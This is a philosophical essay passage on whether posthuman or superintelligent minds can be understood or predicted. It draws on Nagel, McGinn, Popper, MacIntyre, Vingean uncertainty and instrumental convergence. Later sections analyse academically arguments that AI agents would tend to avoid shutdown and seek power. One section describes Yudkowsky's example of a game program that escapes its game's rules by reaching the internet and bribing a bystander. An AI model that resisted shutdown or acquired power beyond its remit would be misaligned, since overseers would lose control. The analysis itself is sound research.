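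We can see that the neighbour is wrong because we know the equations, so the story has an outside observer, the reader. A follower of Davidson can reply that this observer is crucial, because we can state the truths that are beyond the nine-year-olds and translate their language into ours, whereas nobody has stated any of the truths that are supposedly beyond us. But Nagel asked us to imagine that the rest of us did not exist. If every ordinary adult died tomorrow, electricity would behave as before, and the nine-year-old's guess would still be meaningful and right, even though there would be no observer to find that out.

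Nagel's example of the nine-year-olds therefore refutes the general rule that a community with a language can dismiss as senseless whatever its members could never understand, but it doesn't show that there are truths beyond us. The nine-year-olds lack something that most humans have, and most humans may have everything a mind needs to understand any truth.

### Cognitive closure

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the British philosopher Colin McGinn calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if none of its ways of forming concepts could ever allow it to grasp that property or theory. Closure depends on the type of mind, so a monkey may be able to grasp something a rat cannot, and we may be able to grasp something a monkey cannot. A property can be real, and even ordinary, although every existing mind is closed to it.

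McGinn thought that some natural property of the brain accounts for consciousness, but that humans can't grasp the explanation. Through introspection we learn about our experiences but not about the brain, and when we examine brains we find only things spread out in space. He argued that theorising can't fill the gap, because we form concepts of what we can't observe by analogy with what we can, as when we think of molecules as very small objects. This last step looks weak, since physicists use concepts, such as the quantum state, that resemble nothing anyone has seen.

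Daniel Dennett, another philosopher of mind, objected that a monkey isn't puzzled by electrons, because it understands neither the questions about them nor the answers. We do understand the question of how brains produce consciousness. That is a real difference, but understanding a question doesn't guarantee that we could understand its answer. A nine-year-old can ask why magnets attract, and people in Nagel's imaginary world might keep asking without ever being able to understand the answer.

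Even if McGinn is right that our minds are closed to one property, the strong reading requires much more. A posthuman who knew how brains produce consciousness would know something we never could, but we might still understand her ordinary desires, such as wanting food. Her whole mind would be closed to us only if everything she thought and did depended on concepts we couldn't acquire.

### Goldfish

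Vinge had compared humans among posthumans to goldfish among humans. Hanson replied that this assumes a single scale of intelligence, on which no creature can understand anything much above its own level. He thought the sciences of mind suggest a threshold instead. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, and far more restricted ones. According to Hanson, goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding, in which case they don't understand other goldfish either. Humans have general language, so he saw little reason to doubt that someone could explain to us whatever new concepts a better mind required.

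Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, an earlier post to the Extropians list, made the same point as a challenge. Researchers have many concepts for classifying the minds of humans, animals and computers. We can use these to imagine "a zoo of possible minds" and ask which of them somebody might want to build. Anyone who expects incomprehensible gods has to believe that creatures outside this zoo will appear before much of it has been filled, and that they will be the important ones. Hanson admitted that the apparent generality of human language and computation had "seduced" him. He thought enough humans with enough time could understand just about anything important.

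Sullivan was relying on groups as well as individuals. He remarked, in the posts by Finney and colleagues, that it is said no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet people build them. Engineers can do this because an aircraft divides into parts, and whoever designs the wing needs to know only a few things about the engine. A mind might not divide into parts that people can understand separately.

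Nagel's nine-year-olds are also a problem for Hanson's threshold. They have language, can think abstractly to some extent, and can explain things to one another, so they seem to have passed it. If they still could not learn Gödel's theorem, passing the threshold is not enough. Hanson could answer that a whole civilisation of them might learn it in ten thousand years, since nobody has tried the experiment. Time and memory would then be the only obstacles, and others have given a more technical argument for that view.

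### The argument from universality

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a universal machine, which can read a description of any other machine of its type and carry out the same steps. According to the Church–Turing thesis, such a machine can calculate anything that a definite step-by-step procedure can. A laptop can therefore calculate anything a supercomputer can if it has enough time and storage, and so can a person with a pencil and enough time and paper.

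Sullivan, in remarks that Hanson quoted, found it a bit incoherent to use the Church–Turing thesis to argue that machines could think and then expect those machines to exceed what the thesis allows. He compared the gap between humans and superhumans to the one between an old processor and a new one. A difference in kind would be more like that between any computer and a wristwatch. Even if a superhuman found everything humans have learned as obvious as counting, he thought a broad-minded human with enough time could probably follow its further discoveries.

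The physicist David Deutsch defends a similar view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls humans "universal explainers" and argues that other thinkers could surpass us only in speed and memory, which we can make up for with machines. He thinks that if they could understand things we could not understand even with machines, the world would not be explicable, and that believing the world is inexplicable is no better than believing in the supernatural.

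Turing's result supports part of this:

1. A superintelligence that runs on a digital computer is a program.
2. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any program.
3. So a person could carry out every step of the superintelligence's thinking.

She might still not understand what she was doing. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the symbols. Many of Searle's critics replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper. Even if they are right, the man himself doesn't understand Chinese.

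Working through such a mind's thought by hand would also take one person far too long. Suppose the mind performs 10¹⁸ elementary steps a second (an invented figure) and a clerk performs one. The clerk would need about 32 billion years, more than twice the present age of the universe, to work through one second of its thought. If eight billion people could divide the work perfectly, they would finish in about four years, and none of them would need to know what the thought was about.

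Deutsch can answer that we understand things through explanations, and that a good explanation is far shorter than the thing it explains. We can learn most of what we want to know about the air in a room from its temperature and pressure, without following each molecule. This is the better argument, but it goes beyond what Turing proved. The theory of computation doesn't guarantee that every mind has a short explanation, or that humans could acquire the concepts such an explanation would use.

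Sullivan believed that all "undamaged" human beings and other thinking creatures can comprehend the same things. This restriction excludes Nagel's nine-year-olds. But unless we can define damage without referring to what a person can understand, a posthuman could exclude us on the same grounds. Sullivan admitted that he might never know if he was wrong.

Vinge gave some reasons for his intuition that Hanson was wrong, but did not claim to have refuted him. He apologised because several of these reasons depended on assumptions about what superhumans would be like. He was thinking of distributed systems, in which many processes share work across a network. In a later message, among the posts by Finney and colleagues, he explained that the processes in such systems change constantly. If some of them had at least the power of a human mind, he expected "weird things" to happen to the idea of a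 lasting self.

This is a better reason than the goldfish because it identifies how our ordinary way of understanding minds might fail. To interpret someone, we gather what she says and does over time and ask what one person could mean by it all. We can't do that if no one person lasts long enough. But Vinge could explain the difficulty to other humans, which suggests that we might understand how such a mind works in general even if we couldn't interpret what it says. Hanson granted that styles of thought radically different from ours are possible. He also found it hard to object to Vinge's milder claim that progress would become harder to understand than in the past.

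### What insects know about people

Hal Finney considered the possibility that we might be to posthumans as insects are to us. Insects probably don't understand anything, so their failure to understand humans tells us little. For a fairer comparison, he chose something insects do have, a model of the world. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and rests when it needs to. Even if it is a tiny robot, its instincts contain some information about its surroundings.

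Finney then asked whether an insect's model works on humans at its own level of detail, and he thought it did reasonably well. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and some humans do want to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived alongside us. He concluded that we might also be able to predict some simple things about posthumans, even if we could never imagine their mental lives.

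This counts against the strong reading, according to which we can know nothing about what a mind will do if we cannot understand it. The insects are a counterexample, as is the dog that expects its owner to leave when the suitcase comes out. The strong reading therefore needs a further argument, even if closed minds are possible.

Finney's comparison is less comforting than it sounds, though. Insects have useful instincts because, over millions of years, countless insects with worse ones died without leaving offspring. Humans meeting posthumans for the first time would have had no such preparation. An insect's instincts also work only as long as humans behave like the animals its ancestors dealt with. Avoiding large animals didn't save the Xerces blue, a butterfly that died out in the early 1940s as people built over the San Francisco sand dunes where it lived.

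Finney's test also favored the insects because it covered only matters that their instincts handle. People ask questions about posthumans that a butterfly doesn't ask about people, such as whether anyone plans to build on its dune. Knowing to keep away from posthumans would leave most of those questions unanswered. There may be better ways to foresee what a more capable agent will achieve, but they would have to use abilities that insects lack.

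### Posthumans defined by their independence

*The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden 2013) proposes a definition of "posthuman" that doesn't describe a posthuman's mind. Roden uses the term "Wide Human" for the network of people and their languages, institutions, domestic animals and machines. The network includes anything that depends on it to keep functioning and contributes to it in some way, even mobile phones and toothbrushes. A "wide descendant" of humans is anything that part of the network, or an earlier wide descendant, produces through a technical process. Such a descendant is posthuman if technical changes have enabled it to leave the network, or if it descends from something that left. Roden calls leaving the network "disconnection", by which he means gaining the capacity to function and replicate outside it.

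This definition doesn't require posthumans to be cleverer than we are, or even conscious. In one of Roden's examples, people share their thoughts through some rich medium other than language, and eventually lose the ability to have beliefs that a sentence could express. They might then leave human society because they could no longer take part in it. Davidson's argument barely applies to them, since it is about speakers and believers, though he would have doubted that what they had was thought. Roden suggests that some of them might think in both ways and so connect the two groups. We would then face Davidson's question about the Saturnian, whether the go-between was really translating, but we could at least check whether her reports helped us deal with the others.

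Roden also denies that we have grounds to call any posthuman uninterpretable in principle. He argues that if no human could ever interpret some being, this inability would have to be part of a human essence, and he rejects such essences. But on this view goldfish have no essence either, so a sufficiently altered goldfish might learn algebra, even though an unaltered one still couldn't. Roden accepts the same point about us, since he allows that people might be unable to understand posthuman thinking unless technology had changed them to a similar degree.

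He thinks we can learn what posthumans are like only after they appear. He expects disconnection to be "diachronically emergent", which means that nobody can infer the result from the starting conditions without letting the process run. After watching one disconnection, people might be able to predict others of the same type. He concludes that if we want to know whether posthuman lives would be good or bad, we have an interest in making posthumans or becoming posthuman ourselves.

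A definition that leaves the nature of posthumans open is not enough to support this conclusion. The phrase "next year's winner of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry" leaves the winner's age open, but we can still predict that the winner will probably be over fifty. Roden also argues that the only sure way to show that a new technology is feasible is to build a working model. This may prevent us from knowing which sort of posthuman will appear, but we might still be able to say a good deal about each sort in advance.

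The definition also seems too broad. Suppose engineers alter a mining robot on an asteroid so that it can repair and copy itself using sunlight and the local rock. People on Earth then lose contact with it and forget about it. The robot needs nothing from us and leaves descendants, so it counts as posthuman, although it may have less of a mind than a beetle. Roden could exclude it by requiring posthumans to have minds, or aims of their own. But then we would know something about the nature of posthumans before any existed.

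Roden answers a related objection, that his definition might count descendants far less capable than humans as posthuman. He won't require posthumans to be enhanced, because they might lose some of our capacities while gaining others for which we have no concepts. Instead he relies on independence being hard to achieve. The AI systems he had in mind needed people to build and maintain them and human machinery to power them, and he thinks beings less capable than us would be unlikely to become independent. An abandoned space probe fails his test because it can't reproduce. He admits that he can't entirely exclude less capable beings, so the asteroid robot would count if somebody built one.

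Roden can accept that result, much as biologists accept that bacteria are alive. But even without an added condition, his definition lets us predict some things about posthumans. Anything that keeps going and copies itself without human help has to find energy and materials, and repair or replace its parts before too many fail. If its copies differ in ways that they pass on, and some differences help them make more copies, natural selection will act on them. This would be true of any being that disconnected from us in Roden's sense, whether or not we could understand its thoughts.

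## What can be predicted when new ideas and actions cannot

Posthumans would need energy, but we can infer little from this about how they would get it. They might use a method that depends on an idea nobody has had yet, and nobody can list such ideas in advance. Some philosophers have argued on similar grounds that much of the future cannot be predicted, even if humans remain the cleverest creatures.

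### Popper on future knowledge

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, directed his argument at "historicism", by which he meant the belief that history follows laws or patterns from which we can foretell its course. Karl Marx was one of his main examples. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, takes the argument from the preface to Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), where it has five steps:

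1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism, which aims at such a theory, collapses.

McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he expected population to outgrow the food supply. Malthus could not know what people would later learn about farming and birth control. In Marx's case, capitalists learned what to avoid partly from his own published account of how capitalism would collapse.

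Popper called step 2 decisive. He argued that if human knowledge grows at all, "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". Someone who works out next year's discovery, including the evidence for it, has already made the discovery, whereas an astronomer can work out where Mars will be next year without affecting its position.

Popper also claimed to have a formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results. He admitted that the proof was complicated and that many people might doubt its significance. The proof concerns only a predictor's own results, so a chemistry teacher can still predict quite accurately what her pupils will know by June, because she already knows it. The limit therefore affects whoever knows most, and posthumans, like us, could not predict their own future discoveries.

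Popper thought his argument still allowed social forecasts that certain developments will take place under certain conditions, including some forecasts in economics. McDonough gives the example of a forecast that particular tax cuts, in a precisely described economy, will produce growth of 2 to 3 per cent over the next year. Popper was arguing against sweeping, unconditional predictions, such as Marx's claim that capitalism must give way to socialism.

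Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper gets his conclusion from a definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that people will have later and that we lack now, then we lack it by definition. A professor could tell his class that they can't answer the exam questions they don't know the answers to. He would be right, but he wouldn't have proved that the exam contains any such questions. The objection works against Popper's claim to have established his conclusion "for strictly logical reasons", since logic can't guarantee that anybody will learn anything new. It hardly weakens the conclusion itself, because people have kept learning things that no one anticipated and will probably continue to, according to the article.

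Step 3 is more doubtful, because "the course of history" could mean all of history or any part of it. Mises Wire points out that we might be unable to predict most of history and still know that capitalism is doomed. A follower of Popper would answer that somebody may yet discover how to save it. That is a good answer to Marx, but Popper's conclusion holds only for outcomes that new knowledge could change. Whatever doctors discover, there can't be more people over eighty in 2100 than were born before 2021.

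Step 2 also allows for good guesses. In 1964 physicists described a particle, now called the Higgs boson, that nobody detected until 2012. They could state what was later discovered, although they didn't yet know that it was true.

### MacIntyre's wheel

The content of one kind of discovery cannot even be guessed in advance. In *After Virtue* (1981), the Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagines two people talking in the Stone Age. One predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first struggles to find words for a rim, spokes and a hub, then stops in dismay when he realizes that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it by describing it.

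The physicists of 1964 had the concept of their particle but lacked the evidence. The Stone Age speaker can't make his prediction without the concept, and forming that concept is the discovery he would be predicting. Ballor's *Tempering predictions of progress* quotes MacIntyre, who calls the notion of predicting radical conceptual innovation "conceptually incoherent".

MacIntyre used the example of the wheel against managers and officials who claim authority from the predictive power of social science. The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* places the example under the first of his "four sources of systematic unpredictability in human affairs". The others are decisions people have not yet made, the way each person's choice depends on guesses about everyone else's, and accident. He had already argued in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) that the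 things social scientists study lack the predictability that scientific explanation requires.

Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of this but argued that many human events are unpredictable because people's interpretations of themselves help to make the events what they are. Whether two friends who have dinner every Thursday are courting depends partly on what they come to think they are doing. A neighbour could predict every dinner and still get this wrong. Similarly, we might predict where posthumans will gather without being able to tell whether the gathering will be a festival or a court case.

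MacIntyre's argument rules out stating a new idea before anybody has it, but it leaves many other predictions possible. Ballor remarks that we can predict statistically that radical innovations are quite likely, even though we can't know what they will be. He was commenting on a speech in which Bill Gates forecast tablets that recognise handwriting and surfaces that respond to touch. These were combinations of existing ideas, so MacIntyre's argument didn't apply to them. The Stone Age speaker could also have gone on to predict that people would build carts.

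People can often foresee what an invention will be for, because they know what they want. Someone dragging stones might well have predicted that her descendants would find an easier way to move them. Mises Wire mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who expected television, although they did not know how to build one.

We can also know some limits that any invention must respect. An engine that takes in heat at a temperature of T₁ and gives off waste heat at T₂, both measured in kelvins above absolute zero, can turn at most this fraction of the heat into work:

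1 − T₂/T₁

A heat engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and expels it at 300 kelvin can turn at most half of that heat into work. If the laws of thermodynamics are right, this limit also applies to engines that posthumans will design using concepts we lack. Forecasts that nobody will ever find a way to do something are much riskier when they rest only on how hard the problem looks. Allen Brady made this kind of forecast when he predicted that nobody would prove the value of the busy beaver number BB(5), and he was wrong.

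Popper and MacIntyre both describe limits on prediction that already applied in the Stone Age, so neither gives a reason to think prediction fails specifically when superintelligence arrives. Superintelligence might change how soon those limits matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecast about trade stays useful until ten radically new ideas have upset it. The forecast lasts a century if one such idea arrives each decade, but only ten weeks if one arrives each week. This would be a definite version of the weak reading, and it would need evidence about how often such ideas arrive.

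### Running the process in advance

Roden thought that we could learn what posthumans are like only by letting the process that produces them run. Sometimes we can simulate a process on a computer before it happens. Lohse (2024), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, discusses the economist Thomas Schelling's models, in which agents of two types live on a grid. In one version, each agent is content unless more than 70 per cent of its neighbours belong to the other type. Even with such tolerant agents, a random mixture sorts itself into separate neighbourhoods. We can't deduce the final pattern from the rules without working through the moves, but a computer can do this faster than real households could relocate. Lohse sees no reason to deny that the result is a prediction.

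Simulation helps only if we know the rules, and even then MacIntyre's argument still applies. A simulation detailed enough to show a Stone Age village inventing the wheel would contain a design for the wheel, so whoever ran it would have the invention first.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Vinge tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Like the Stone Age speaker, Vinge would have had to think of the character's brilliant plan himself to show it to readers, but he could have told them that it worked. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on a reference website to which Yudkowsky contributed, quotes Vinge's recollection and builds on this difference between a plan and its result.

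Its main example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If you could predict Deep Blue's every move, you could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they must have given up any ability to predict its moves by their own thinking. They could have run a second copy of the program, but then the copy would have worked out the moves. They still knew that Deep Blue would try to win. "Vingean uncertainty" is the state of being unsure what a more capable agent will do but confident of the result it will reach.

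Chess ratings make it possible to put numbers on this. In a simplified game with no draws, a player whose rating is D points higher than her opponent's wins with a probability of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a gap of 800 points, this is 1/1.01, or about 99 per cent. Suppose an observer finds 30 moves equally likely on the stronger player's next turn. By the measure used earlier for the expert's forecast, her uncertainty about the move is log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, while her uncertainty about who will win is about 0.08 bits. If she is as uncertain about each of the player's forty moves, her uncertainty about the whole sequence is about 196 bits, but she is no less certain about who will win.

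A smaller advantage makes the result harder to predict, even if the next move is no harder to guess:

| Rating gap | Chance that the stronger player wins | Uncertainty about the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 200 | 76% | 0.80 bits |
| 400 | 91% | 0.44 bits |
| 800 | 99% | 0.08 bits |

A player can be unpredictable without being skilled. Arbital describes a second player, RandomBlue, that picks each move at random using the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's move in the same position. You are exactly as unsure of RandomBlue's next move as of Deep Blue's, but you expect to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought very unlikely, you conclude that you missed something and are less likely to win, whereas if RandomBlue makes the same move, you conclude that it is probably a blunder.

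Identical beliefs about each move can lead to opposite beliefs about the game, which may seem odd. The probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's moves reflect your ignorance of which move is best. Deep Blue looks for the best move, whereas RandomBlue picks moves at random using your probabilities, so your ignorance leads it to make mistakes. Arbital attributes the oddity to our lack of "logical omniscience". We can't work out everything that follows from a position, so we need a separate belief about how well Deep Blue chooses.

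### What the forecast depends on

The 99 per cent forecast depends on knowing the player's goal. Suppose the strong player can lose as reliably as she can win, and there is an even chance that somebody has secretly told her to lose. Her chance of winning is then half of 99 per cent plus half of 1 per cent, which is 50 per cent. The observer's uncertainty about the result rises from 0.08 bits to 1 bit, though the player is as skilled as before.

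Predicting a winner from skill also requires a record of earlier contests. A chess rating summarises the results of many games that started from a level position. A grandmaster who starts without her queen may well lose to a good club player. Nobody has a comparable record of contests between superintelligence and humanity, or knows what position each side would start from. If "capable" just means "likely to get what it wants", then the claim that a superintelligence will get what it wants because it is so capable is true by definition, and gives no reason to expect such an agent to exist or to defeat anyone in particular.

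Finally, chess has a closed set of rules. If a closed game is also very simple, we may be able to predict even the moves. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategy, because the human can play perfectly too. Superhuman play is impossible in this game, and we can predict the result without ratings.

### When the rules are open

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that even noughts and crosses takes place in a larger world. He imagines a program that turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face. The rules of the game limited only where the program could put its noughts.

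An agent is "cognitively uncontainable" for us in some domain if we can't think of all its possible strategies or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board but easy to contain in the wider world, where the novice knows that it won't knock over the pieces. Yudkowsky is concerned with agents that would be uncontainable in the real world. Such an agent need not be smarter than we are overall, since a program that searches among options humans handle badly may surprise us and still do worse than a person would.

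He calls an agent *strongly* uncontainable if it knows facts we don't and can use them in strategies we wouldn't recognise as successful, even if we saw them in advance. Someone trying to cool a house in the eleventh century might understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces. But if we showed her a sketch of an air conditioner, she couldn't tell that it was a better plan, because she wouldn't know the facts that make it work.

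Under Vingean uncertainty, she could still predict some outcomes. If we told her that people in a thousand years would also dislike hot rooms and would be far better at making machines, she could reasonably predict cooler houses. But she could not predict that air conditioners would warm the streets outside or help large cities grow in deserts.

These side effects are a serious gap in the chess comparison. Knowing an agent's goal helps us predict the outcomes it is trying to bring about. Chess spectators care about the same outcome as the players, but people who worry about posthumans mostly want to know what will happen to humans, which may be a side effect of some other project. Someone could have correctly predicted that builders in San Francisco would get the houses they wanted and still have failed to foresee the extinction of the Xerces blue butterfly.

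### Doing without a known goal

Perhaps we can predict some things about an agent without knowing its goal. Arbital's page gives the example of finding a giant alien machine that contains hard metal pipes and superconducting cables. We could guess that the pipes were meant to keep their shape and the cables to carry power efficiently, even if we had no idea what the machine was ultimately for. If we can recognise an agent's means without knowing its ends, we may also be able to predict those means.

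This is the idea behind the instrumental convergence thesis, which Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, put forward in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012. It holds that a few intermediate aims, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, are useful for so many final goals that we should expect many intelligent agents to pursue them. For example, an agent can't fetch coffee or make paperclips if it no longer exists. The thesis matters to people who fear that superintelligent machines would seek power over humans, but it would apply equally to biological posthumans.

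In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) makes the thesis precise. He considers an agent choosing between paths, each of which leads to further choices and finally to an outcome. Because chance may affect the outcome, each path gives the agent a set of "lotteries" to choose from, where a lottery assigns probabilities to outcomes. On this account, having more power means having a wider range of lotteries available.

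He represents our ignorance of the agent's goals by assigning its preferences at random, under three conditions: no outcome is more likely than another to be a favourite, no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and the agent almost certainly cares about something. The agent then chooses whatever gives it the best result on average, and picks at random between equally good options.

Suppose such an agent must choose between a room that offers only tea and a second room that offers tea, coffee or milk. Ignoring exact ties, the agent likes coffee or milk best two times in three and enters the second room. If it likes tea best, either room will do, so it tosses a coin. It therefore enters the second room with a probability of 2/3 + 1/6, or about 83 per cent. Tarsney proves more generally that if one path offers everything another does and something more, a random agent is more likely than not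 to take the path that offers more.

Sometimes an agent's choice is certain. For example, an agent might have two drinks machines to choose from. The first ignores the buttons and gives each of three drinks a third of the time. The second gives the drink the agent selects half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all three drinks will use the second machine, whichever drink it likes best. By Tarsney's corresponding theorem, a random agent will almost surely choose a path that widens its range of lotteries "in every direction". It would even accept a small enough risk of something bad to reach that path.

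Tarsney applies these results to survival. A destroyed agent can do nothing, so only one lottery is available to it. If it survives, it can get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it usually has other choices. He acknowledges that this involves some idealisation. For example, people may react differently to an idle but intact machine than to a wrecked one.

Free information also fits, because an agent that learns something can always act as it would have acted anyway. I. J. Good proved a related theorem, that free information never has negative value for an agent of this kind. Tarsney finds the case for resources "a bit more tenuous", because it depends on money or energy being useful for every possible end.

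These results apply to fewer choices than one might hope. Most real choices involve trade-offs, and each path closes off something that another leaves open. It is tempting to say that the path with *more* options still confers more power, even if they are different options. Tarsney shows with an example that this won't always help us predict the choice:

| Path | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
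|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first option | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second option | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we swap the names of the first two outcomes, Down offers the equivalent of every option that Up offers, plus one more. But an agent will go up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down if it prefers outcome 2. The two preferences are equally likely, so we can't use the extra option to predict which path the agent will take.

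Tarsney also proves that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options. In many situations we would therefore need to know something about an agent's final goals before we could use the thesis to predict what it will do. He thinks the thesis is more useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense, because an agent that could bring about any outcome would have every lottery available, so no other path could offer it anything more.

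### Dreamland

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that writers often treat as one. The first is that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An argument that machines will disempower humanity needs a still stronger claim, that they will pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

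He then examines theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In one of their examples, an agent can shut down for good or enter one of two rooms, each containing several states it can move between. They shuffle the agent's values for the states in every possible way. At least as many of the shuffled versions favour a room as favour shutdown, because a room has more states that could be assigned a high value. Turner and colleagues infer that agents will tend to avoid being switched off, and conjecture that agents will also tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

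Thorstad replies by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave. Each state is some harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem implies that agents will tend to go there. Turner and colleagues could accept this, but then anyone worried about a dangerous machine could offer it Dreamland. Or they could say that a sensible agent would see that these states are all much the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide to what an agent will do.

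The same difficulty arose for people who treat all possible futures as equally likely, since their probabilities depend on how they divide up the list. But it doesn't affect all the results equally. Suppose we divide tea into fifty kinds and put all fifty in both rooms, with coffee and milk still only in the larger one. The larger room still offers everything the smaller one does, so a random agent is still more likely to enter it. But its favourite is now coffee or milk only 2 times in 52, so the chance that it enters the larger room falls from 83 per cent to about 52 per cent. Tarsney's theorem about inclusion therefore still holds under this kind of relabelling, but it may give us only a very slight reason to expect one choice over the other.

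Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. If it values shutdown most, it will shut down, no matter how many other possible agents would not. Tarsney can answer that random preferences represent our uncertainty about the agent. That is reasonable if we know nothing about its goals, but engineers don't choose goals at random, and anyone who knows how they trained a system has some evidence about what it values. Tarsney takes the thesis to describe a default, and he is unsure how hard it will be to train that default out of a machine.

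Thorstad is more optimistic. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that a machine can recognise limits that its instructions leave out, but it is weaker evidence that a machine with the power to act would respect them. Thorstad is also trying to predict what the machine will do by finding out what it values, which the instrumental convergence thesis was supposed to make unnecessary.

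## What separates supported speculation from unsupported

Tarsney and Thorstad can argue about whether superintelligent agents will seek power because both have stated what the prediction depends on. Many claims about the same period, such as the one about posthuman gardens, are unsupported speculation and give a critic nothing to examine. Three questions help identify such claims.

1. Does the claim exclude anything? If every possible future would fit it, nobody learns anything from it.
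2. Does it name the assumption that carries it? A reader can then ask whether the assumption is true, even if the prediction is about the year 3000.
3. If the claim were false, would we see something earlier? If so, we can learn about it before the event.

A "no" to the third question weakens a claim the least. An asteroid approaching from the direction of the sun may arrive without warning, but astronomers have good grounds for warning about such asteroids in general. If the answer to all three questions is no, the claim is no better supported than its opposite.

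### Light, colonies and bliss

In the 1998 debate, Nielsen offered faster-than-light signalling as something that even dominant machines would almost certainly be unable to do. One message that outran light would refute him. His claim rests on Einstein's special theory of relativity and on the assumption that nobody can send messages into the past. Suppose that a signal takes a time Δt to cover a distance Δx. According to the theory, an observer moving in the same direction at speed v finds that the trip takes

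Δt′ = (Δt − v·Δx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. If the signal travels at 2c, then Δx is 2c·Δt, and Δt′ is negative for any observer moving faster than half the speed of light. For her, the signal arrives before anyone sends it. If the receiver is moving away from the sender at more than 80 per cent of the speed of light, and replies with a signal that travels at 2c by her own measurements, the sender gets the answer before asking the question.

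If Nielsen were wrong, physicists might well see evidence of it early. In 2011 an experiment called OPERA seemed to show neutrinos, which are very light particles, reaching Italy from Geneva about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Within months the team traced most of the discrepancy to a badly connected optical cable. Nielsen also pointed out that people can discover such limits without any new physics. In 1982 two groups used facts physicists had known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, so we may learn more about what posthumans can't do before any exist.

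Bostrom predicted in the same debate that a superintelligence would colonise space in a spherical wave, moving at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He would be wrong if it stayed at home or sent out only a few slow probes. Such a wave is physically possible, but the prediction also requires the superintelligence to want distant matter and energy. Bostrom came close to explaining why it would when he suggested that the colonisers would arrange matter to contain as much as possible of whatever they valued. But an agent satisfied with a limited amount of something might have no reason to leave. The instrumental convergence thesis would support his prediction, though Tarsney found the thesis weakest on resources.

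We can also look for earlier waves. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a wave moving at half the speed of light would cross it in about 200,000 years, a tiny fraction of the galaxy's age of more than ten billion years. If superintelligences had often arisen in it and behaved as Bostrom expects, a wave would probably have reached us by now. Nobody has seen any sign of one. Bostrom can answer that no superintelligence has arisen nearby, while Vinge suggested that other civilisations are too strange for us to interact with. The lack of any sighting is consistent with both answers. We can also infer less from it about faster waves, because they give less warning. If a wave started 1,000 light years away, we would see it 1,000 years before it reached us at half the speed of light, but only about ten years before at 99 per cent of the speed of light.

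"Life after superintelligence will be blissful" is much weaker speculation. If "blissful" can mean whatever posthumans turn out to feel, the claim rules out nothing. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was more definite in a 2005 passage quoted by Thorstad (2024) in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Kurzweil expected an end to ageing, illness, pollution, hunger and poverty, and thought that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, would make almost any physical product cheap. A single hungry village would refute his prediction about hunger. But nanotechnology supports only the claim about cheap products, and cheap products might not end hunger, since farmers already grow enough food for everyone and hundreds of millions of people still go hungry.

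The prediction that abundance will lead to bliss assumes that the people in charge of the machines will want others to be happy and will succeed in giving the machines that aim. Bostrom stated a similar assumption in 1998, when he wrote that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless somebody made a serious mistake. Once the assumption is stated, critics can check it against the evidence about who the creators are and how often they make serious mistakes.

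### If and then

A writer can also state an assumption and then forget it. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) finds this in much of the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement. An "if and then" statement begins with a technology that might be possible and ends with a consequence that needs attention now, so the writer ends up treating an improbable future as inevitable.

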